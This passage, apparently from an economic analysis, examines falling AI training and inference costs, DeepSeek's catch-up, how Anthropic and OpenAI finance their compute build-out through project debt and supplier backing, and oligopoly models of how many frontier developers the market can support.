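| 10 times | $67 million | $4.5 million |
| 16 times | $42 million | $1.8 million |
| 60 times | $11 million | $125,000 |

Even with no algorithmic progress, the frontier run would cost 27 times as much as the matching run after two years, so the gap is large whatever the disputed rate of progress is. That rate greatly affects how many organizations could afford to match the old model, since plenty of firms and universities could find $4.5 million but far fewer could find $50 million. The bottom row is hard to believe, because none of the lines that ran for two years fell nearly that fast.

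These figures cover only the final training run. A follower can skip many of the experiments the leader paid for, but it benefits from new chips only if it buys or rents them.

### What DeepSeek spent

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided the best-known test of this arithmetic when it released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. V3 cost $5.4 million to train, compared with $340 million for GPT-4.5, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026).

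The $5.4 million can only be the cost of the final run. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers, a run of that size costs between $4 million and $18 million, so $5.4 million leaves nothing for experiments, failed runs, staff or data. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the compute behind V3 would have cost about $24 million to $44 million. That is cheap by American standards but several times the $5.4 million in the headlines.

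Du attributes the 63-fold difference between V3 and GPT-4.5 to architecture. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a small part of the network, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of compute. But GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as many operations largely because OpenAI was attempting a much bigger model, and nobody showed that V3 was its equal. Du is therefore comparing the cost of following the frontier with the cost of trying to advance it.

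GPT-4 is a fairer benchmark. It cost around $80 million at rental prices in March 2023. If the cost of matching it fell by a factor of 4.47 a year, it would have been about $6 million by December 2024, almost exactly what V3 cost. V3 was the better model, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend. The agreement is partly luck, because the GPT-4 estimate could be off by a factor of three. Still, DeepSeek's achievement looks like ordinary catch-up, done well by a company that few people outside China had been watching.

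R1 had a bigger effect on prices. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word), while OpenAI charged $15 for the same amount with o1, its first full reasoning model. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, because no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit at this price, which Du doesn't show. But even if DeepSeek was losing money, OpenAI still had to compete within months with a comparable product that sold for 96% less.

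### How far behind are open-weight models?

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. The gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier is one of the simplest measures of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) still used a lag of a few months to a year for open-weight models in general. The measurements behind these estimates predate the frontier models of 2026, so the gap may have changed. Because distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks, the lag in practical work is probably longer.

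Open-weight models also compete on price. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, across much of the low and middle price range. Closed models offered the best value across most of the top end.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading developers have more to sell than their newest model, because they are also cutting the cost of older capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna offered the same score for 0.04 cents a question. An open-weight developer therefore has to beat the leader's current small model, which is much harder than beating its old large one.

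### The price of a token and the price of a task

Running costs follow the same pattern as training costs, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what is being priced.

Token prices have fallen sharply at the low end of the market. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, and Google's far better Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in 2025. Du finds no such trend among flagship models, but that is partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million tokens. Any flagship whose price falls to $5 or less drops out of the group.

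The cost of a finished job, however, also depends on how many tokens it takes, which varies enormously. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took OpenAI's o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell threefold rather than almost ninefold. The LessWrong analysis, by contrast, found that the newer, smaller of two Alibaba Qwen models cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and it generated far more tokens.

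In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. The cost fell 13-fold a year, more slowly for games and faster for mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues, who studied a shorter period, found a 5- to 10-fold fall each year.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. They looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so price competition keeps margins small. After removing the effect of better chips, they were left with a fall of about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this figure. It also notes that cutting the compute a model needs in use by a factor of ten takes roughly 10 to 100 times more compute in training. Developers therefore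 achieve part of the fall in running costs by spending more on training, which only pays off if they have many users.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, the list price of a token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. All of the fall came in 2025, when new models offered more capability at similar prices. The adjusted price did not fall from January to July 2026, although the data are compatible with anything from a 17% drop to a 32% rise.

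Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Zhu averaged over all the models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid, while Roodman and Bye followed a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Their buyer also gains when a model needs fewer tokens, which a price per token cannot capture. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the data were too limited to establish a decline or rule one out. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate. Most customers switch less often than Roodman and Bye's ideal buyer, so their bills for the same work have probably fallen by much less than 13-fold a year.

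Costs have risen for customers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a frontier model through a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress over time was associated with higher spending per question.

### Do reasoning models create a lasting cost?

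The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasters have neglected this rise. Many of them extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially for seven years. Ord writes that over those years models also became 4,000 times larger and produced about 100,000 times more tokens per task, and that the forecasts leave out what the work will cost.

He argues that reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, helps largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. Longer outputs add to the cost of every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. He also thinks that reinforcement learning by itself improves performance little for the computing it takes. In a chart that OpenAI published for o1, using 100 times more computing to run the model raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20%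 to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI agreed with much of this but disputed that the burden would last. If a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, and the cost falls tenfold a year, the task will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the chart behind the 10,000-fold figure, and other research suggests that a better training algorithm can double the slope.

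Epoch AI has the stronger case about any particular task. Several independent measurements show the cost of a fixed capability falling, though they differ on how fast, while Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning is based on a few points in one company's charts. But his concern still applies to customers who move to harder tasks as soon as a model can do them. They pay the $50,000 each time and gain little when last year's task gets cheaper.

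Whether $50,000 is a lot depends on what a person would charge for the same work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of the models' ability, where they succeed about half the time. That share hasn't grown as the tasks have got longer, which suggests that the bills are rising because the jobs are bigger.

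### What is a few months' lead worth?

A leading developer has to earn back its spending before others catch up, and it may not have long. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the tenth model was little more than four months behind the first.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 66% per quarter at first, compared with 32% per quarter two years later. At the initial rate, the price falls by about three-quarters in four months. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competition and better technology remove it. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* doubts that developers can make large profits from such a brief advantage, and asks why any customer would stay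 loyal.

So far, customers have repeatedly paid extra for the leading models. In Du's data, reasoning models cost 19 times as much as other models at the end of 2024. The premium vanished when R1 arrived in early 2025, but a quarter later it was back at 23 times, though these averages are based on only a handful of models. Anthropic's accounts also support this. In the first half of 2026, its revenue exceeded the compute cost of serving paying customers by about $14 billion, more than twice the minimum estimate of what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Some of that margin came from a general shortage of computing capacity, so it overstates what customers were paying for the lead itself.

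Redwood's 3% figure helps explain why companies don't wait for prices to fall. Suppose a company pays a person $100 for a task that a new model can do for $3. In four months the price may be under $1, which would save the company about another $2 per task, but until then it would pay an extra $97 for every task it needs done. The leading developer could charge $30 and still find buyers, but only until a second developer has a model that does the same job and can charge $25. The value of a lead therefore depends mainly on how many other developers reach the same level, and how soon.

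## Who pays for the build-out, and can it continue?

Data centres take years to pay off, but the lead they give an AI developer may last only a few months. Developers mostly rent their computing power, so someone else has to buy the chips and build the data centres first. Hyperscalers have paid for much of this with profits from their older businesses. As the costs outgrow those profits, more of the money is coming from lenders, suppliers that want to sell more chips, and investors who buy shares.

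### Cash from older businesses

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. That was more than double the $105.8 billion they spent a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. The other four fell short by a combined $31.8 billion or more and drew on savings or raised money to fill the gap.

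PYMNTS points out that companies often borrow to buy assets that will earn money for years, so raising money is not in itself a sign of trouble. But it makes the build-out more dependent on lenders' and investors' willingness to fund it. If the five companies' spending rises another 60% in a year, as TrendForce forecasts for a wider group of cloud companies, they will need 86% more operating cash to pay for it themselves.

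The simplest way for a hyperscaler to fill the gap is to issue an ordinary corporate bond. The lender has a claim on the whole company, so Google's advertising profits can help repay a loan for a data centre, which keeps the interest rate low. Anthropic can't borrow on such good terms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, gives its credit rating as BB+, one notch below investment grade. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, hopes to reach investment grade and borrow more "at some point in the future". For now, investors lend against particular machines, buildings and rental contracts, an arrangement known as project debt.

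### Borrowing against Anthropic's rent

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for data centres.

The chip financing works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years.
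2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the transaction (a special-purpose vehicle), borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the group, which includes Blackstone and several banks.
3. The vehicle buys the racks of chips as they arrive. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
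4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers any remaining loss on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

The debt has three parts, or tranches, with different levels of protection.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Repayment after a default |
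|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

On $24 billion, the difference between the A2 and B rates is $660 million a year. The A2 investors also get paid before the B investors and would have accepted a lower rate for that reason alone, so Broadcom's promise, or backstop, is worth less than $660 million a year to them.

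Suppose Anthropic defaults while the full $34.5 billion is outstanding, and the racks sell for half that amount, about $17 billion. The A1 and A2 investors get all of the proceeds, Broadcom pays them the remaining $13 billion they are owed, and the B investors lose everything. If the racks sell for $31 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B investors recover about $1 billion of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom's risk therefore depends heavily on how much used AI chips would sell for after a leading developer has defaulted.

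Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% takes roughly $8 billion a year, which is nearly all the revenue Anthropic had when it announced the plan. The lenders were betting that revenue would grow, and by May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion.

Apollo (2026) called the deal the largest private financing ever. It is meant to be the first of many, since Broadcom (2026) says the platform is designed for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion.

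### Google's support for the buildings

Separate lenders finance the buildings that house the racks. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic.

TeraWulf, the developer of one of the sites, Lake Mariner, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is delivered, under a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

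Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish construction. Epoch AI suggests that the risk of delay helps explain the 7.75% rate. The building lease also lasts twice as long as the chip lease. In the early 2030s, somebody will have to install new equipment at Lake Mariner, or keep using the old chips, to earn the money to pay rent for the second half of the building lease.

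### Suppliers as shareholders

Broadcom and Google support these loans because they make money when more TPUs go into use. This is vendor-supported financing, in which a supplier uses its good credit to help a customer buy. Suppliers also invest directly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply computing capacity expected to cost more than $20 billion.

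When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of the companies that make or rent out the chips it uses now own part of it.

In what critics call circular financing, a supplier invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. Nothing is necessarily wrong with each step, but the orders may be weak evidence of what the final customers are willing to pay.

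Circular funding is still significant at Anthropic but no longer dominant. The $26 billion equals more than a third of the payments Anthropic has promised for the following year, but customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so they cover most of its current bills. The guarantees matter more than the share purchases because they let Anthropic use far more of other people's money than its record would justify.

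### Anthropic's $900 billion

Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft of its prospectus, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. It filled in the table in an amendment of 2 November, with a total of $895.4 billion, which had risen to $900.9 billion by 10 November. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible spending because those agreements have no fixed dollar amount.

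CNA and Hindustan Times give the sums and terms for five of the largest arrangements.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161 billion | Only if there is a default |
| Google | $121 billion | No, it must pay the difference if it uses less |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, it must pay the difference if it uses less |
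| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. About half of the total falls due before December 2030, so the payments due from late 2027 to the end of 2030 average almost $120 billion a year. Much of the rest stretches to 2045.

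Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and attributed the loss mainly to its $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

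The high price of short-term capacity also helps explain why Anthropic signs such long contracts. It has to turn customers away or pay a steep premium if it reserves too little, but it pays for idle chips if it reserves too much. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it expects its use of short-term capacity to keep rising in the near term.

The much bigger net loss, $104 billion in nine months, is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because about $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss for the company.

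Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In the November listing, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, above the initial range of $70 to $78. The listing and the private placement together raised more than $107 billion, though some of this went to existing shareholders. Anthropic had expected to keep about $84.6 billion at a price of $74 a share. With its existing cash and investments, that would total roughly $217 billion, enough to cover its commitments for a little over two years, assuming no revenue and no other costs.

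### OpenAI's larger promises

OpenAI has promised to spend more, but outsiders know less about the terms. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion and its projected 2025 revenue at $20 billion. OpenAI then forecast a $74 billion operating loss for 2028, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue. Its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026.

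These figures are too old to compare directly with Anthropic's autumn accounts, because OpenAI's revenue and contracts have probably changed a lot. The $1.4 trillion total also has no published payment schedule. It may include capacity that OpenAI can delay or that partners help pay for, as SoftBank, Oracle and MGX are expected to do in its Stargate project.

OpenAI's planned power capacity is a better guide to what it may soon owe. Its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, and each costs $8.5 billion a year, Epoch AI's estimate for a typical site, OpenAI's bill would be about $100 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five biggest deals would together cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Both companies need to become several times larger within a few years just to pay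 for what they have planned.

### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Much of the debt for Anthropic's project was arranged in early 2026, before its revenue surged. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backstop, so they were willing to take some risk on Anthropic itself. The same kind of arrangement then worked for five data centres. If these loans perform well, lenders will have a record to judge by, and later deals could be larger and cheaper.

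The November listing supports this view, because Anthropic raised a record sum from investors who were already worried about AI spending. But the evidence for project debt comes from one developer during a boom, and most of the chip loan depended on Broadcom. If Broadcom backed the same share of a 20-gigawatt programme, it could be liable for up to $580 billion. It would also have to compensate lenders when demand for its chips was weak, so it would lose sales in the same year. More established companies can share this risk, but their number is limited and they mostly depend on the same boom.

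Many professional investors have doubts about the build-out. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase it. AI's customers sound more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget. That survey ran between May and July, however, and executives can change their plans more easily than a company can get out of a ten-year lease.

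Slowing growth is the sceptics' best evidence. Anthropic's revenue rose about 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay for its commitments. The shortage of computing capacity could also explain the slowdown, since Anthropic can't sell more than its chips can produce. Another quarter of results won't settle the question, because a new model or a large delivery of chips could lift sales temporarily.

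Anthropic has forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Reaching that from its third-quarter pace would take growth of roughly 75% a year, much slower than its earlier 47% a quarter. At $195 billion in revenue, compute payments of almost $120 billion would take about 61%, close to the 58% that compute took in the third quarter. The commitments look affordable if the forecast is right, but they would be hard to pay if revenue fell far short.

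### How much of the world's compute is left?

Even with willing lenders, OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. They probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share rises by a third each year.

| Years from the start | Share of the two leaders | Growth left for everyone else that year |
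|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

Epoch AI rounds the final share to about 80%. For the two leaders to reach it, other users, including Google, Meta and the many companies that run open-weight models, have to accept much slower growth. These users can bid against the leaders, so prices may rise before the share comes close to 80%. By May 2026, when Epoch AI published its estimate, the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% that year.

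The timing depends on how much faster the leaders' compute grows than the world's. If the leaders' compute grows 3.5-fold a year rather than fourfold, their share of the world's compute reaches only 43% after five years. If theirs grows fourfold a year while the world's grows just 2.5-fold, their share reaches 100% in under three and a half years.

Epoch AI calculates that for the leaders to keep growing fourfold after that, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of last year's world economic output. If spending levelled off, progress would continue because companies would still add new and better chips each year, but computing power at the frontier would grow much more slowly than it has in recent years.

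### If revenue falls short

Suppose Anthropic owes $120 billion for compute in 2028, roughly the average for that period. Its financial position depends on how much of its forecast comes true.

| Revenue in 2028 | Left after compute commitments |
|---|---|
| $195 billion (the company's forecast) | $75 billion |
| $98 billion (half the forecast) | –$22 billion |
| $68 billion (no growth after the third quarter of 2026) | –$52 billion |

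Staff, partner fees and other costs added about $5.6 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge, a rate of about $22 billion a year. If these costs stayed at that level and revenue stopped growing, Anthropic's $217 billion would last until about 2030. A disappointing year wouldn't bankrupt the company, but it would make new contracts much harder to sign.

Anthropic's easiest saving would be to end the SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That would save around $37 billion a year and leave SpaceXAI with a very large number of chips to rent out in a weak market. Cutting research would save much less because Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon for the capacity. Stopping a training run would save money only if Anthropic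 could use the chips to serve customers or rent them to someone else.

New orders would probably fall before borrowers defaulted on existing debt. If lenders doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI would keep growing, they could refuse new loans while both companies were still paying for earlier ones. Chip designers and memory makers would then lose sales immediately, even if no one defaulted. The hyperscalers would still have their existing contracts, but they would also have half-finished data centres and less reason to start new ones.

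If a developer did default, lenders would depend on the value of the equipment and on the guarantors. Owners might find new tenants for the data centres, especially where power is scarce. Chips lose value faster than buildings, and selling many used ones at once would push prices down further. Google could lose money in several ways, because it owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and guarantees the rent on its buildings. Broadcom would owe money on the leased racks just as its sales of new ones fell.

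The chips would still work. Whoever bought or rented them cheaply could train models for a fraction of what the original owners had paid. This could include developers that could never have raised the money to build the data centres.

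## What does economic theory say about how many developers can survive?

A developer has to pay for research before it can sell anything, and it eventually has to recover that cost from its customers, no matter who owns the chips. Economists agree that this fixed cost is large and rising, but some expect one or two developers to survive at the frontier, while others expect lasting competition. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how fast the market grows, how hard developers compete on price, and how much buyers will pay for a better model.

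### The natural monopoly argument

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, written when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected a few firms to dominate the frontier, with intense competition behind it. Their case rested on economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale arise because developers have high fixed costs and a low cost per answer, so their average cost falls as they serve more customers. Economies of scope arise because the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday, so adding a use costs far less than building a separate product.

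A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose each developer spends *F* on development and *c* on each unit of output, and customers want *Q* units in total. One developer can supply them for *F* + *cQ*. Two developers together spend 2*F* + *cQ*, however they divide the sales, so the second adds *F* to the total cost. Almost any software product is a natural monopoly by this test.

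The test identifies the cheapest arrangement, which may not be the one that emerges. Vipra and Korinek observe that a single producer would be efficient because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs. But a company enters the market when it expects to profit, even if its entry is wasteful for society.

Many companies entered the market. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024; revised version published in *Economic Policy*, 2025), Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three of a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. The leaderboard asks people to choose the better of two answers, and its scores implied that OpenAI's top model would beat Google's only 55.3% of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's 57.7%. Buyers could easily substitute one model for another, and many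 observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale and scope to favour concentration. Rising development costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too, and they were unsure whether costs or the market would grow faster.

### How many firms can cover a fixed cost?

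A standard model of entry shows how the two forces offset each other. Suppose buyers spend a total of *S* on AI models each year whatever the price (unit-elastic demand), and each of *n* identical developers pays *F* a year for development. As in Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition, each developer decides how much to supply, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total.

1. If total output is *Q*, the price is *S*/*Q*. A developer that supplies *q* units earns *Sq*/*Q* − *cq* before its fixed cost.
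2. Supplying one more unit brings in some revenue but slightly lowers the price of everything the developer sells. It expands until the extra revenue equals the extra cost, which happens when *S*(*Q* − *q*)/*Q*² = *c*.
3. Since the developers are identical, each supplies *Q*/*n*. Substituting this for *q* gives a price of *c* × *n*/(*n* − 1).
4. At that price, 1/*n* of revenue is left after running costs. Each developer has revenue of *S*/*n*, so it earns *S*/*n*² before its fixed cost.
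5. New developers enter as long as *S*/*n*² is at least *F*. The market therefore supports about √(*S*/*F*) of them, rounded down.

| Total spending (*S*) | Fixed cost of each developer (*F*) | Number of developers | Price above running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 | 11% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3 | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 10 | 11% |

When *F* is $10 billion and *S* is $100 billion, three developers earn about $11 billion each before fixed costs. A fourth would reduce that to $6.25 billion each, so all four would lose money.

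A tenfold rise in fixed cost therefore removes seven of the ten developers, and a tenfold rise in spending restores them. If fixed cost grows 3.5-fold a year, the recent rate for frontier training runs, and spending only doubles, the number of developers falls by about a quarter each year, from ten to three in four years. If both grow 3.5-fold, the number doesn't change. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the data. If the estimate of *F* is four times too high, the predicted number of developers is half what it should be.

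### Why a price war can leave one survivor

Developers compete fairly gently in Cournot's model. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms usually set prices and let buyers choose. If two developers sell identical products and have enough capacity to serve everyone, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. They keep undercutting each other until the price equals running cost, which leaves nothing to pay for development.

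A company that foresees this will not become the second developer. Only one developer can cover its fixed cost, however large the market is, and it can then charge a monopoly price. With *S* at $100 billion and *F* at $10 billion, one developer survives under Bertrand competition and three survive under Cournot competition. If developers avoided price competition and always kept half their revenue after paying running costs, five could survive.

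Low prices are therefore weak evidence that competition will last. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before a shake-out left a few dominant firms. They suggest that rising costs were partly why three smaller developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, accepted deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024.

Capacity limits can reduce price competition. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if firms choose their capacity first and their prices afterwards, the result can be the same as in Cournot's model, because no firm gains by attracting customers it can't serve. AI developers do roughly this when they reserve computing power in advance. But if demand then falls short, a developer with idle chips has good reason to cut its prices. The market would therefore be closer to Cournot's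 model when computing power is scarce and closer to Bertrand's when there is a surplus. A developer that covers its costs in an average year might still fail when demand is weak.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that price competition was weak in early 2026. In the first half of the year, it spent about 15% of its revenue on compute to serve paying customers, which left a margin of about 85%. In Cournot's model the margin is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of firms, so 85% would imply hardly more than one firm. That margin leaves out some costs of serving customers, such as partner fees, and the shortage of capacity was holding prices up. Even so, Anthropic's prices were clearly no longer barely above running cost, as prices had seemed to be in 2024.

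This counts against *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which argues that open-weight models have already caught developers in a "commodity trap", where prices are close to running costs and developers still have enormous fixed costs to pay. The argument could still prove right once capacity is plentiful.

### When developers choose their own fixed costs

So far *F* has been a given, like the cost of the smallest workable factory. But in AI, each developer decides how much to spend on development. The economist John Sutton analysed such decisions in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries in which companies could spend heavily on advertising. He called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost, because firms choose how much to spend.

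If buyers will pay more for a better product, a quality lead is worth more in a larger market, so every firm has a reason to spend more on quality as the market grows. The added revenue can then go into bigger budgets at the same few firms instead of supporting new ones.

A simple version of the model adds quality to Cournot competition. Here, an AI model has twice the quality if buyers will pay twice as much for each unit of its output. Raising quality by 1% raises development cost by β% but doesn't change running cost.

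- If one developer raises its quality slightly above its rivals', each 1% adds 1% of 2*S*(*n* − 1)²/*n*³ to what it earns. It also adds 1% of β*F* to its costs. The developer stops when these amounts are equal.
- New developers enter until each one's earnings just cover its fixed cost, so *F* = *S*/*n*².
- Putting the two conditions together cancels out *S* and leaves (*n* − 1)²/*n* = β/2.

The number of developers then depends only on how expensive it is to improve quality.

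| Increase in development spending needed to double what buyers will pay | β | Number of developers, for any market size |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 2 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 3 |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 6 |

Suppose doubling the value of a model takes ten times the spending. When the market grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion, it still supports three developers, and each can afford to spend about $111 billion instead of $11 billion. If *F* were fixed at $10 billion, the larger market would support ten developers.

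Nobody has measured β for AI. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. That would put the industry near the bottom of the table, with about six developers. But performance on a test is a poor guide to what buyers will pay. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may be worth far more if it can finish a job that used to need a person. Customers were willing to pay many times more for the first reasoning models, which suggests that some improvements belong nearer the top.

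Several features of frontier AI fit Sutton's theory. Buyers pay a premium for the best models, and Anthropic put most of its additional computing into R&D despite a shortage. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton explained that an industry can stay fragmented if research on one kind of product doesn't help with others, because a heavy spender gains only a small part of the market. Frontier AI has stronger economies of scope, since a better general-purpose model appeals to programmers, lawyers and students at once.

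Other evidence fits Sutton's result less well. The result depends on quality improvements mainly raising fixed costs, but frontier AI models have also become much more expensive to run. Buyers with easy tasks therefore have good reason to choose an older or smaller model, which leaves room for other suppliers.

Anthropic's fixed cost has also grown more slowly than its revenue so far. In the model, each of the *n* developers has a fixed cost that stays at 1/*n* of its revenue as the market grows. Anthropic's spending on R&D compute equaled about 90% of its revenue in 2025 but only 36–40% in the first half of 2026. The later figure would match two or three firms in the model, or fewer if research staff were included. These are one company's results during a shortage, so they can't establish a trend.

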